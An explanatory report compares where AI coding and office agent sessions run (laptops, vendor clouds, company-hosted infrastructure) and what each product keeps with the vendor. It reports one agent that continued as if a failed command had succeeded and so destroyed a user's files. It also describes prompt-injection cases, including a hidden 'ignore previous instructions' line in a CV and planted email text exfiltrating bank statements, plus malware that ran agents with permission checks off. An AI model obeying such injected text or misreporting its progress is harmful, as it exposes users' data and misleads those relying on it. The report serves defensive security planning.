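# Running AI agent sessions on company infrastructure instead of employee laptops: the security case and its limits

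## How an AI agent session works and where it can run

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program that lets it act. Unlike a chatbot, which answers in text and leaves the user to apply the answer, an agent can open files, run commands, search the web or send a message, read the outcome, and continue until it finishes the task. An *agent session* is one run of an agent on a task, from the user's request to the finished result. Developers commonly run agents on their own laptops, within reach of their own files and passwords. Some companies now move this work onto machines they operate themselves, usually in their own cloud account, partly for security. How much this improves security depends on which parts of the work move off the laptop.

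### The agent loop

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, explains the process with a small job for Claude Code, its coding agent. A developer asks it to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. That file holds program code, and the tests are short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. The session then runs like this:

1. The agent program sends the model the developer's request, together with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request to run the command `npm test`. The program runs it, and three tests fail.
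2. The program sends the model the same material again with the test output added. The model asks for the contents of auth.ts and of the file that holds its tests, and the program reads both.
3. After another round trip the model asks for an edit to auth.ts and a second run of the tests. The program does both, and all three tests pass.
4. The model receives that result and replies with a sentence reporting the fix. The reply contains no request for an action, so the loop ends and the developer gets the sentence.

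The model produced four replies, which specified five actions. A language model only takes in text and puts out text, so the program around it, called the *harness*, carried out the actions. The harness calls the model in a loop, carries out the actions specified in its replies and passes the results back to it. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which examines the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as "a model plus a harness", with everything except the model on the harness side. A harness can be tiny. One of the eleven fits in roughly 100 lines of code, and the loop itself takes up 18 lines in the teaching agent that Valente built for *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) to show how the parts fit together.

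The loop has two halves. *Inference* is the computation in which the model processes its input and produces its next output. *Tool execution* is the running of the commands, file edits and service requests specified in that output. The two halves usually happen on different machines. For example, when a developer runs Claude Code in a terminal, the tests run on the laptop while the model runs in a data centre.

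Models keep nothing from one request to the next, as Valente explains, so the harness has to rebuild the relevant history and send it each time. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, adds each tool's output to the end of the previous input and sends the whole thing again. In the example above, the contents of auth.ts went to the model with the third request and again with the fourth. So when an agent reads a file on a laptop or any other host, the file's text leaves that machine unless the model runs there too.

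Sessions vary widely in length. Valente's agent needed about seven tool calls per task on ten small programming jobs, whereas Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds before it answers the user. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the history grows too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary.

A company or user can also set rules that make the harness block certain tools or commands, or ask a person before running them. A rejected request doesn't end the session. According to Anthropic, the model receives the rejection as the result of its request and typically tries a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed.

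### Credentials, connectors and transcripts

The harness can run tests on a local file without a password. But to send the fix to GitHub, where many teams keep their code, the harness or one of its commands must present a *credential*, which is a password, key or token that proves the right to do something. On a laptop, this is often the developer's own credential, which carries all of the developer's rights. The alternative is a *session credential*, a short-lived key or token issued for one session with only the rights that session needs.

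An agent works with services such as email, chat or a document store through a link called a *connector*. Codex usually makes these connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for attaching tools to models. Limits on the agent's commands may not cover connectors. Codex, for example, can run commands in a *sandbox*, an environment that restricts which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach, but Bolin points out that this applies only to the tool Codex uses to run shell commands. Tools connected through MCP must enforce their own limits.

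The *transcript* is the stored record of a session's prompts, model outputs, actions and their results. On a developer's machine, Claude Code writes it as a plain text file in the user's home directory, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The transcript is the best account an investigator has of what the agent did. It also contains a copy of whatever the agent read, so it needs the same protection as the original files.

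### Prompt injection

The harness feeds the model the user's request and the contents of files, web pages and emails as one stretch of text, and the model has no reliable way to distinguish instructions from the other material. In *prompt injection*, someone exploits this by placing text in material an agent reads to make the agent follow their instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of recruitment software that asks a model to score a CV. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply. In the coding session above, a similar line could sit in a comment in the test file. Programmers can prevent a comparable weakness in databases, SQL injection, by keeping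 commands and data strictly apart. David C doubts that prompt injection can ever be prevented as completely, because a model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C therefore recommends limiting what the surrounding system can do once the model has followed injected instructions, and much of the case for moving sessions rests on that advice.

### Coding agents and office agents

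The damage a fooled model can do depends on what the agent can reach, and different jobs require different access. A coding agent needs a copy of the code, the tools that build and test it, the online registries that supply ready-made software packages, the service where the team keeps its code, and sometimes an internal database. A company can provide nearly all of this on a fresh machine. The agent submits its work as a proposed change, which a colleague can inspect before it takes effect.

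An agent for office work needs access to the user's mailbox, calendar, chat, shared documents, and perhaps websites where the user is already signed in. Little of this is stored on the laptop's disk. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a user asking an agent to answer overnight email. Planted text in one message causes the agent to find the user's bank statements in the mailbox and send them to the attacker. The agent could reach the statements because it needed mailbox access to answer the email.

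Moving that session to a different computer would not change its access to the mailbox, because that access goes through a connector. Moving a coding agent off the laptop, by contrast, cuts off its access to everything on the disk that isn't part of the project, unless someone copies those things across. Coding agents also read tickets and chat messages through connectors, so the distinction isn't strict, but it explains why moving a session improves security more in some cases than in others.

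### Three places a session can run

The location that matters is the machine that carries out the agent's actions. Inference may happen on another machine, and the user may be watching from a third.

When a session runs on the employee's laptop, the harness and the commands run on the same computer that the employee uses for everything else. The company may well own the laptop, but the problem is that the agent shares it with the employee's browser, documents and saved logins.

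A *vendor-hosted session* runs in the cloud of the firm that sells the agent. The vendor starts a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), copies the code onto it and runs the harness there. The customer can adjust settings such as network access and setup scripts, but the vendor operates the machine and the underlying network.

*Company-controlled infrastructure* means machines and networks that the company runs in its own cloud account or data centre. The company decides what software each machine has, which network it joins and who can log in, although in a cloud account a provider such as Amazon or Google still owns the hardware.

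A service called the *control plane* still has to receive users' requests, queue the sessions, assign them to machines and show them to users. A *runner*, a program on a company host, picks up queued sessions and executes them. Anthropic offers this arrangement in public beta as self-hosted environments. The developer chooses the company's environment when starting a session. A runner inside the company's network then claims the session from the queue, copies the code and starts the harness. Anthropic operates the control plane and still receives the conversation, including the results of tool calls.

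Moving a session off the laptop does not necessarily put it under company control. Anthropic uses "cloud session" for any session that runs somewhere other than the developer's machine, and by default these sessions run on Anthropic's infrastructure. An employee who starts a default cloud session therefore sends a copy of the company's code to another firm's computer. If the company wants to keep its code on machines it operates, this is worse than running the session on the laptop.

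Anthropic's hosted version may still be safer than the laptop. The user's GitHub credentials never enter the virtual machine, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web*; a proxy outside the machine adds them to requests. Anthropic recommends its own hosting to most enterprises because it is simpler, according to its *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute*. A company that hosts its own sessions needs engineers to set up and maintain the machines.

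With Anthropic's Remote Control feature, a user can steer a session from a phone while it keeps running on their own computer. Anthropic's *Continue local sessions from any device with Remote Control* states that "nothing moves to the cloud". OpenAI has an equivalent for Codex. According to OpenAI's *Remote connections*, the phone sends prompts and approvals, while the files, commands and credentials all come from the connected computer. If that computer goes to sleep, access stops until it wakes.

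For a security team, a laptop session controlled remotely is still a laptop session, with one more device that can send it instructions. A phone can also steer a session on a company server, but that session is under company control because it runs on the server. An OpenAI guide to the remote-control feature calls the phone "the control plane", while this report uses the term for the service that queues and assigns sessions.

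### Why sessions started on laptops and why they leave

Developers' laptops were the obvious place to start running agents because they already had the project files and working build tools, and the developers were already signed in to the services they used. An agent in a terminal can run any command that its user can run, so a new user had almost nothing to set up. This convenience also created the security problem, because nobody had to decide what the agent should be able to reach.

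Remote sessions also have practical advantages, which may have done more than security to make them attractive. A laptop sleeps when its owner closes it, which is a much bigger problem for a job that takes all afternoon than for a two-minute fix. *Meet the all new Codex Cloud* (VeitB, 2026), which announced OpenAI's September 2026 relaunch of its cloud service for Codex, opened by saying that users could close their laptops while their agents kept working. A developer can also run several remote tasks at once, each on its own machine with its own copy of the code. Parallel sessions are possible on a laptop too, but they share its processor and memory, and they can collide if they edit the same files in the same folder.

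Both benefits are reasons to move sessions off the laptop, but a vendor's cloud also provides them, so they don't explain why a company would run the machines itself. Anthropic lists other reasons for doing that: sessions can reach internal services without exposing them to the public internet, engineers can install the company's own tools in advance, and source code and build products stay on infrastructure the company controls. Only the last is mainly about protection. The first gives the agent access to more systems, which is useful for the work but calls for more care.

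Some software companies had moved programming off laptops before AI agents arrived. They used *cloud development environments*, which are ready-made workspaces on remote servers. The personal site ramimac.me describes Stripe's 2022 publicity for its own system as a turning point, but says the idea never spread far beyond a small group of software start-ups. It argues that agents have now proved the value of these environments, which start quickly, behave predictably and keep secrets in one place instead of scattering them across laptops. The site is advocating for the approach and gives no measurements, but these features clearly suit agents.

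A company that already has remote workspaces for its developers can run agents in them without adopting a new hosting product. The Codex app, for instance, can log in to a remote server and have the agent run its commands there. But these workspaces were made for people, who keep their credentials in them, so an agent running in one can inherit much of the access it would have had on the developer's laptop.

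## Which parts of a session move and which stay with the vendor

Vendors use "self-hosted" for several different arrangements. Cursor, a coding agent, made its self-hosted version generally available in March 2026. The customer runs the machine that edits files and executes commands, but the harness stays in Cursor's cloud and model requests go through it. Coder's *Self-Hosted Doesn’t Always Mean What It Implies* (2026) pointed this out in May. Coder sells a competing product, but Cursor's own documentation confirms the point. AI News Hub's *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Cloud Agents to Run AI Code in Private Networks* (2026) was wrong to say that enterprises could now run agents "entirely within their own infrastructure".

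SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). On 30 November, Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reported that Cursor was now called Grok Build and had kept its harness. The self-hosting documentation still uses the old name, so anyone comparing products will see both names.

### Six components

A vendor and its customer can divide six parts of a session between them, and each matters for a different reason.

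- *Tool execution* takes place on the machine that holds the working copy of the code. Whoever runs that machine controls the files on it and the internal services within the agent's reach.
- The operator of the *harness* can read each file and command output that goes into a request to the model.
- Whoever hosts the model for *inference* receives the full text of each request.
- A break-in at the place that stores the *credentials* exposes every system they open.
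- The *transcript* usually outlives the session, so whoever stores it keeps a lasting copy of what the agent read.
- The operator of the *control plane* can send work to the company's machines, and if the service fails, nobody can start a session.

### A Claude Code session on a company machine

Self-hosted environments for Claude Code became available on 7 August 2026, according to *Claude Code Self-Hosted Environment Feature Arrives* (Kazue, 2026). Anthropic's *Self-hosted environments* describes how a session runs. Suppose a developer opens Claude Code in a browser, picks the company's environment from a menu and asks Claude to fix the failing tests in auth.ts.

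1. Anthropic's control plane puts the session in that environment's queue.
2. The company's runners regularly ask Anthropic's servers for work. One with free capacity claims the session and receives a lease, a temporary exclusive right to run it.
3. The runner clones the repository, which means that it copies the project from the service where the team keeps its code. It signs in there with credentials that the company has configured.
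4. The runner starts a Claude Code process on the same host. This process is the harness, and it runs the tests and edits the file.
5. While it works, the process streams events to Anthropic, and the developer follows them in the browser. The runner keeps asking for work, which renews the lease. If the runner goes silent, the lease lapses after about 60 seconds, and Anthropic's server later puts the session back in the queue for another runner.

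Every connection, including those to Anthropic, starts inside the company's network, so the company doesn't have to open its firewall to incoming traffic. This makes the runner harder for outsiders to reach, but it doesn't limit what the session sends out.

The repository copy, the build products, the secrets and any files the session creates stay on the company's machines. The prompts, the model's replies and the tool results go to Anthropic, so it receives the text of auth.ts and any customer record the tests print.

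By default, the runner exits when its sessions finish, and the company's server software can restart it with an empty disk. Anthropic warns engineers that any edits the agent hasn't committed to the project's history are then lost, unless the company has written a script to save them. Anthropic stores the transcript of the conversation so that the developer can resume the session from another device.

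A company can send model requests to Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, where it uses Claude through its own cloud account. Anthropic still receives the whole conversation, because the process sends it in the event stream. The settings and policies that the company's administrators manage on claude.ai no longer reach these sessions.

Organisations can't use self-hosted environments if they have a zero data retention agreement, under which Anthropic doesn't keep their prompts and outputs, or if they use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. This excludes some hospitals and other customers with very sensitive data.

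Anthropic also keeps some influence over the parts that move. Its control plane sends the standing instructions for each session, which the harness passes to the model. The company can issue its own session credentials, but the script Anthropic suggests reads the developer's identity from a token that comes with the session, so the company's service relies on Anthropic to identify who started the session when it grants access. If the company turns on the optional GitHub proxy, its github.com traffic goes through Anthropic's servers.

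### Products that leave the harness with the vendor

Cursor's Self-Hosted Machines move less of the session than this. The company installs a worker, Cursor's equivalent of a runner, which opens a long-lasting connection to Cursor's cloud. To fix auth.ts, the harness in that cloud would send the worker the command to run the tests, receive the output, pass it to the model and send the next command. Writing for Cursor in *Run cloud agents on machines you manage*, Pertschuk acknowledges that this output may contain code and that Cursor may process and store the transcripts.

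Cursor rewrote its documentation for the feature on 2 September 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026). Cursor's *Self-Hosted Machines* says the worker sends out file contents, terminal output, code changes, screenshots, results from local MCP tools and routing data. The worker also uploads screenshots, videos and log references to Cursor's storage for display next to a proposed code change. A company can stop those uploads by blocking two network addresses, and the agent will keep working. It can't block file contents and terminal output, because the model needs them to do its work. A setting named Privacy Mode prevents Cursor and the model providers from training on the code, but the worker still sends it.

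Credentials on the machine stay there. If an administrator turns on secret syncing, some workers also receive passwords and keys that the team has stored with the vendor, Cursor.

Claude Code's arrangement lets the company run the harness, while Cursor's leaves it with the vendor. This makes little difference to confidentiality, because both vendors receive the conversation. Running the harness does give the company some control, since it can start the harness through its own script and choose who performs inference. Both arrangements still rely on the vendor's control plane. Anthropic can queue sessions and Cursor can send commands, so an attacker who took over either service would have a route to machines inside the company's network.

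The label doesn't guarantee that the company runs the machine. Cursor's My Machines option lets a developer connect a laptop, which puts the session back on the kind of machine the security team wanted to avoid. Workers can also run at outside hosting firms such as Modal, E2B or Vercel. In that case the code sits on a third party's computers, and the company has one more supplier to assess.

Coder's Agent Relay, in private preview since September 2026, places Cursor's agent in a workspace that the company hosts with Coder's software. Coder's *Introducing Agent Relay* (2026) explains that Coder registers with Cursor as a pool of computers. When a developer starts a session, Cursor requests a machine, Agent Relay launches a workspace, and the two connect. Coder's firewall and audit log then apply to the agent's work, and the log links each action to the person who requested it.

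Coder illustrates Agent Relay with a bank that has licensed a cloud-hosted agent but can't get it past its security team. Coder says that with Agent Relay, "code and secrets stay inside the bank's VPC", the private network in its cloud account. That may well be true of the secrets, but it's true only of the full copy of the code, because Cursor's harness still needs the contents of the files that the agent reads. Later in the announcement, Coder concedes that the agent's reasoning loop and model requests remain with the provider. Coder was blunter in a post from May, when it was comparing Cursor with its own product, and said that with Cursor, pieces of code leave the customer's network. By September the two firms were partners.

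### Products that move the harness and the records too

Anthropic has a separate service, Claude Managed Agents, for developers who build their own agents. It has gone through three stages, which show how much the meaning of "self-hosted" can vary within one product line. In the first, Anthropic ran everything. In the second, which Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced, customers could host the sandbox. Tool execution moved to the customer, but the agent loop stayed on Anthropic's infrastructure. So did the session record, which the hosted service keeps on its own servers, according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*.

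The third stage opened as a private beta on 12 November 2026. Anthropic announced in *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) that customers could now host the harness, sandboxes, credentials and session history. To do this, the customer operates a server, its database and the workers that run the agent's tools, according to Pogorelec's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026).

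The model still runs elsewhere. The customer can send requests to it through Anthropic, a cloud provider or its own gateway, but as Pogorelec notes, "prompts go out and completions come back". A zero data retention agreement, if the customer has one, covers the requests that go to Anthropic. This makes the arrangement much stricter than self-hosted Claude Code. According to Anthropic, a company that sends its requests to Bedrock and keeps the session history in its own database sends no stream of conversation to Anthropic.

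Replit (2026), whose product builds apps from users' descriptions, announced a similar option in October, also as a private preview. Its whole platform, including the harness, runs in the customer's cloud account. Replit promises that companies can develop with core data "without any of it ever leaving your premises". It lists computing, storage, the file system, integrations and the harness as parts of the platform, but not a model, so a buyer should ask where inference happens before relying on that promise. Replit also sells a lighter version, likewise called "Bring Your Own Cloud", that moves only the finished apps.

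To keep inference inside as well, a company has to run the model on its own hardware. Coder Agents, which Coder compared with Cursor in May, allows this. The harness and control plane run on the customer's machines, and the customer either connects them directly to a model provider or supplies its own models. With its own models, it can run the system in an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection.

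Smith (2026) reported on 1 October, in *IBM Moves Its Bob Coding Agent Inside the Firewall*, that IBM offers the same choice for Bob, its coding agent. Bob can run on a company's own premises, including at air-gapped sites, with licensed models that IBM supports there. IBM also offers a hybrid version that runs Bob inside the company but connects it to outside model services. The hybrid version still sends prompts out, so "on premises" is no more precise than "self-hosted".

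### A vendor's machine with access to the company's network

OpenAI's Codex Cloud keeps the session on OpenAI's machines, but the customer can connect those machines to its private network through Tailscale, a service for building such networks. Tailscale described the feature on 6 October 2026, after discovering that OpenAI had built it. An administrator creates a reusable key and enters it in the settings for the cloud environment. Each new Codex machine uses the key to join the network and leaves after going offline.

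The agent can then use internal web services and test systems. It can't accept incoming connections or log in to other machines over SSH, the usual tool for remote command lines. Even so, Tailscale warns that by default Codex could reach nearly everything on the private network. It advises customers to label the agent's machines and write narrower access rules for them.

A company doesn't have to host sessions to give agents access to internal services, although Anthropic and Cursor both list such access as a reason to self-host. Codex Cloud provides this access while OpenAI holds the working copy of the code. That arrangement may suit a company whose main problem is an internal package registry that the agent can't reach, but it doesn't help one that wants to keep its source code off other firms' computers.

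### The products side by side

The table shows who holds each component. "Company" means the customer holds it, on its own hardware or in its own cloud account. The entries are based on the vendors' product descriptions, which are weaker evidence than measuring the traffic would be.

| Product | Release status | Tool execution | Harness | Inference | Credentials | Transcript | Control plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
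| Codex Cloud | Rolling out, October 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, including the key to the private network | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Cursor (now Grok Build) Self-Hosted Machines | Generally available, March 2026; new documentation, September 2026 | Company | Cursor | Through Cursor | Company; Cursor too if syncing is on | Cursor may store it | Cursor |
| Coder Agent Relay with Cursor | Private preview, September 2026 | Company | Cursor | Through Cursor | Company | Cursor may store it; company has an audit log | Cursor for sessions, company for workspaces |
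| Claude Managed Agents, self-hosted sandbox | Public beta, May 2026 | Company | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Code self-hosted environments | Public beta, August 2026 | Company | Company | Anthropic, Amazon or Google | Company | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Managed Agents, fully self-hosted | Private beta, November 2026 | Company | Company | Anthropic or a cloud provider | Company | Company | Company |
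| Coder Agents | On offer by May 2026 | Company | Company | Chosen provider, or company | Company | Company | Company |
| IBM Bob, air-gapped | Announced around 1 October 2026 | Company | Company | Company | Company | Company | Company |

Tool execution is the only part of a session that runs on company infrastructure in every self-hosted product. The setups that move the most parts to the company are mainly the newest and least widely available. For example, customers must request access from Anthropic to use fully self-hosted Managed Agents.

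### "It runs in our network, so our data stays in our network"

This inference sounds reasonable, and vendors' marketing encourages it. It depends on several premises, and most of them fail for most of these products.

The security case assumes that the whole session runs in the company's network. With Cursor's Self-Hosted Machines, only tool execution runs there. With Claude Code, the harness runs there too, but the queue, the user's view of the session and the stored transcript stay with Anthropic.

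A harness running inside the company network still sends data out if the model runs elsewhere, and it may also do so for other reasons. The programmer Simon Willison found remnants of a function that had uploaded everything to Google Cloud in the code of an earlier Grok Build tool, which ran in the user's own terminal. The tool's developers seemed to have disabled the function, but while it worked, running the harness locally gave no protection against it.

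Each session sends only fragments of the codebase outside the company, so an attacker who stole the transcripts of ten short sessions would get the files the agent opened in them, not all the code and its history. But the agent picks those files according to the task, and nobody sorts them by sensitivity first, so an agent fixing a pricing formula will read that formula. Over months of daily use by a whole team, the fragments could add up to much of the codebase.

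The company can also move inference into its own cloud account. But as the Claude Code case shows, the vendor still gets the conversation if the harness sends it a second copy. The company also has to trust Amazon or Google with the text, which many companies accept because they already keep their databases there.

The inference holds when the company runs all six components, as with Coder Agents and the company's own models or with IBM Bob at an air-gapped site, and the agent has no connector or open web access through which data could leave. With the other products, the full repository, the build outputs and the machine's own files stay in the network, but whatever the agent reads may leave it.

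### A bank under the EU's resilience act

Vendors of self-hosted agents mention banks more than any other customers, and European Union law addresses banks' dependence on such vendors. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) regulates how banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies manage their computer systems and the outside firms that supply them.

Constantin (2026), in *Coder launches Agent Relay with SpaceXAI*, argues that Agent Relay does not change a bank's position under the act. Cursor still performs the planning and inference, so it remains what the act calls an information and communication technology (ICT) third-party service provider. The bank must still register the relationship, write a proper contract for it and plan how to leave.

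Article 3 of the act defines such a provider as a business that provides ICT services, which are "digital and data services provided through ICT systems" to users on an ongoing basis. Neither definition depends on who owns the machine that edits the files, so a subscription under which Cursor's cloud plans each step and returns the next command easily fits the definition of an ICT service. Under Article 28, the bank must list the contract in a register that its supervisor can inspect, and it remains fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations whatever it outsources.

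Constantin's summary is a little too broad on exit plans. Articles 28 and 30 require exit strategies and extensive audit rights only for services that support a "critical or important function", meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. An agent that the bank relies on to repair its payment system might qualify, but one that writes tests for an internal holiday calendar would hardly do so. The bank has to assess this before it signs, and the worker's location isn't enough to decide it.

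Coder's argument for Agent Relay is too broad when it says that regulated industries can't use vendor-hosted agents because source code, credentials and customer data can't leave the company's perimeter. A bank's own policy or other laws may forbid it, but the act's articles on outside providers don't. Article 30 covers providers that process customers' data, and requires the contract to name the countries or regions where they process and store it. Under the act, a European bank can therefore use a vendor-hosted agent if it manages the relationship as the act requires. It must still meet those requirements if it hosts the execution itself.

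Self-hosting makes some of these requirements easier to meet. If the vendor never holds the repository, the bank has less to retrieve when it leaves and less to check when it audits. The vendor still keeps the transcripts, though, so the bank would need terms for their return or deletion.

Self-hosting execution doesn't protect the bank against losing the service. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI gave SpaceX notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, with a proposed cut-off on 12 November. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it didn't trust SpaceX to respect its terms of service. Access was later extended with no announced end date, according to AlternativeTo. A bank that ran Cursor's workers in its own data centre and used OpenAI's models had eleven weeks' notice of the proposed cut-off and no part in the decision. Article 29 directs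 banks to consider this kind of risk in advance by asking how easily they could replace a provider and whether a long chain of subcontractors would keep them from monitoring the service.

If the bank runs the harness itself and can send model requests to more than one provider, it can switch when one withdraws. Fully self-hosted Managed Agents lets the bank choose which provider it uses to access Claude, but limits it to Anthropic models. Coder Agents lets it change models too. If the bank runs a model on its own hardware, it can keep working through an outage at any vendor. It would still depend on someone for updates and support, and the contract for those may well count as an ICT service too.

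### The case for vendor-hosted sessions

Anthropic recommends its own hosting to most teams, and Cursor recommends its managed cloud. Anthropic counts sessions against a customer's usage in the same way wherever they run, so it doesn't charge more for hosting them. The advice could still be self-serving, since a customer on the vendor's machines may find it harder to leave.

The main argument against self-hosting is the work it takes. A company that hosts Claude Code sessions has to build the runner's software image, keep it up to date, operate the machines and control their network. Each runner serves one owner at a time, normally the developer who started its first session, so if 300 developers use the service at once, the company needs at least 300 runners. It can start them on demand, but then it also has to operate the program that starts them. Fully self-hosted Managed Agents also require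 a server and a database. If the company falls behind on this work, its agents could run on badly maintained machines inside its own network, which may be more dangerous than a well-run machine at the vendor.

Vendor hosting also provides much of the protection that companies hope to get from self-hosting. Cursor gives each agent in its cloud a separate virtual machine and deletes it afterwards. Customers can restrict which internet addresses the agent contacts, limit secrets to particular environments and connect privately to their own code servers. The session no longer runs on the laptop, and the customer has no machines to patch.

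Company hosting, in products such as Claude Code and Cursor, keeps the full repository, the build products and the machine's own secrets from ever reaching the agent vendor. How much this helps depends on where the company already keeps them. A chip designer whose code has never left its own data centre gains much more than a company that uses GitHub's servers and has already accepted that an outside firm holds all its code.

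Some companies have practical needs that no vendor's cloud can meet, such as building software that requires special hardware. Others forbid storing source code with an outside firm. If that rule covers only the repository, the company may satisfy it by hosting the execution. If it covers any piece of source code, Claude Code's self-hosted environments and Cursor's Self-Hosted Machines both break it the first time the agent opens a file, and the company needs a product that lets it run the model as well.

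## What an agent can reach on an employee's laptop

Nearly all the products described so far take tool execution off the employee's laptop, whatever they leave with the vendor. Many security teams want that change for its own sake. Their argument runs like this:

1. An agent runs with the rights of the person who started it.
2. That person's laptop holds logins, keys, private files and network connections that have nothing to do with the task.
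3. Agents make mistakes, and outsiders can mislead them.
4. One bad session can therefore do damage far beyond its task.

The conclusion follows only if nothing restricts the agent's access to the rest of the machine. Approval prompts and sandboxes are meant to restrict it, so the argument depends largely on how well they work.

### The user's rights

An agent started in a terminal has its user's permissions. Wiesen confirms in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex has these permissions unless something restricts it.

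By default, Codex can read files almost anywhere, but it can write only in the *workspace* (the folder where the user started it) and can use the internet only if the user allows it. So the first premise, which is true of an unrestricted agent, is only partly true of Codex as OpenAI ships it.

An agent with permission to read almost anywhere on the laptop could open a tax return in the Documents folder while fixing auth.ts. Cutting off the agent's internet access wouldn't keep the tax return private, because the harness would still send whatever the agent reads to the model.

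### What is on the machine

12 Grams of Carbon's *Agentics*, an essay by a developer who uses Claude Code, advises readers to bar agents from a short list of files. Most of the table below comes from that list. The last two rows list things that both developers and office workers have.

| On the laptop | Usual place | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| SSH keys | `~/.ssh` | Remote servers, and often the service that stores the team's code |
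| Cloud credentials | `~/.aws/credentials` | The company's account with Amazon's cloud |
| Application secrets | `.env` files in project folders | Databases and paid services that the program uses |
| Package registry token | `.npmrc` | Private packages, and sometimes the right to publish new versions |
| Saved server logins | `~/.netrc` | Whatever servers the developer has saved there |
| Browser sessions | The browser's profile folder | Sites where the user is already signed in |
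| Private network connection | The running system | Internal websites and databases |

An office worker's laptop has fewer keys and more documents, such as downloaded contracts, salary spreadsheets and a synchronised copy of the department's shared folder. The essay also lists the personal material that collects on any work computer, including photos of passports and credit cards. Some agents can also operate the screen. Claude does this on the real desktop, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, but it needs the user's permission for each application.

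The second premise is true of almost every laptop, but the possible damage varies enormously with how the company manages credentials. If developers' cloud logins expire after an hour, a stolen credentials file is of little use the next day, whereas a permanent administrator key kept on disk can give access to the whole cloud account.

### Approval prompts

The oldest protection is to have the harness ask the user before it runs a command. This can stop both mistakes and attacks because a person sees each command first, but in practice there are too many commands to review. Until OpenAI built a sandbox for Windows, Codex users there had to either approve nearly every command, even ones that only read a file, or let Codex run everything unchecked.

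People who click "approve" over and over pay less attention to what they are approving. Anthropic calls this *approval fatigue*. *Agentics* describes a shortcut that always starts Claude Code with its permission checks off, which its author set up after getting tired of pressing Enter "every 30 seconds." At that pace a user would face 120 prompts an hour, and a planted command that copies a key to another server might look much like the others.

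The essay also cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may well be harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But it means that most prompts interrupt people without changing what the agent does, which is how people learn to stop reading them. A better test would mix dangerous commands in with routine ones and count how many of the dangerous ones users caught.

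Anthropic responded by having classifiers, models trained to sort requests, make some of the decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI also recommend sandboxes as a remedy. If the operating system already prevents a command from doing serious harm, the harness can run it without asking, so prompts are rarer and more worth reading.

### Incidents on developers' machines

On 26 August 2025, attackers published poisoned versions of Nx, a popular build tool for JavaScript projects, on the npm package registry. Installing one of them ran a script that collected GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The script also looked for command-line agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. If it found one, it started the agent with permission checks off and a prompt to search the disk for wallets and other sensitive files. The script then posted the results in a public repository under the victim's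 GitHub account. The security firm GitGuardian counted 2,349 distinct secrets in the leaked material.

The Nx attack is strong evidence that developers' laptops hold credentials worth stealing. It is weaker evidence about the risk from agents, because the malware already had the developer's rights and took the tokens itself. The agents gave the attackers a ready-made search tool. Moving agent sessions off the laptop wouldn't have protected a developer who kept installing packages there. It would have helped if an agent had installed the package on a fresh remote machine, where the script would have found only the credentials for that job.

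A month earlier, someone had slipped a prompt into version 1.84.0 of Amazon's Q extension for the VS Code editor, with an instruction to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped the version to customers but later said a syntax error had kept the code from running.

Agents have also destroyed files without any attacker. In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a user of Google's Gemini CLI, reported asking it to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, the agent carried on as if it had worked, and the files overwrote one another as it moved them. Sandboxes offer little protection against such mistakes inside the project folder, where the agent has to be able to write, so backups and version control are more useful there.

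### Sandboxes built into the operating system

The most serious objection to moving agent sessions off laptops is that a company could instead restrict what an agent can reach on the laptop. Vendors have put a lot of work into making such restrictions practical.

With a sandbox of this kind, the harness launches each command with reduced rights, and any program the command starts inherits the same limits. For the tests on auth.ts, this covers the test runner, the packages it loads and anything those packages launch. The harness can apply these limits with Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, or with bubblewrap on Linux. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex uses these tools automatically in its default permissions mode.

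Windows had no ready equivalent, so OpenAI built one and published Wiesen's account of the work on 13 May 2026 (*Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox*, 2026). Wiesen's team first considered Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine. It would have isolated the agent well, but Codex needs the developer's actual copy of the code and tools, which a blank machine doesn't have. Windows Sandbox is also not included in the Home edition of Windows.

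OpenAI's own design uses Windows permission identifiers to limit which files a sandboxed command can change. Every user and group has an identifier, and each folder has a list of the identifiers that may write there. OpenAI created an extra identifier that belongs to no person and gave it write access to the project folder. When a sandboxed command tries to change a file, Windows checks that the user account has permission and that at least one of a few identifiers attached to the command does too. Both checks pass in the project folder, but the second normally fails in the user's Documents folder, so Windows refuses the change.

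Codex's sandbox also makes a few places inside the project read-only, including the `.git` and `.codex` folders, so commands can't rewrite the configuration in them. This answers an objection in *Agentics* that an agent able to read and write files can escape most guardrails because its own configuration is stored in files.

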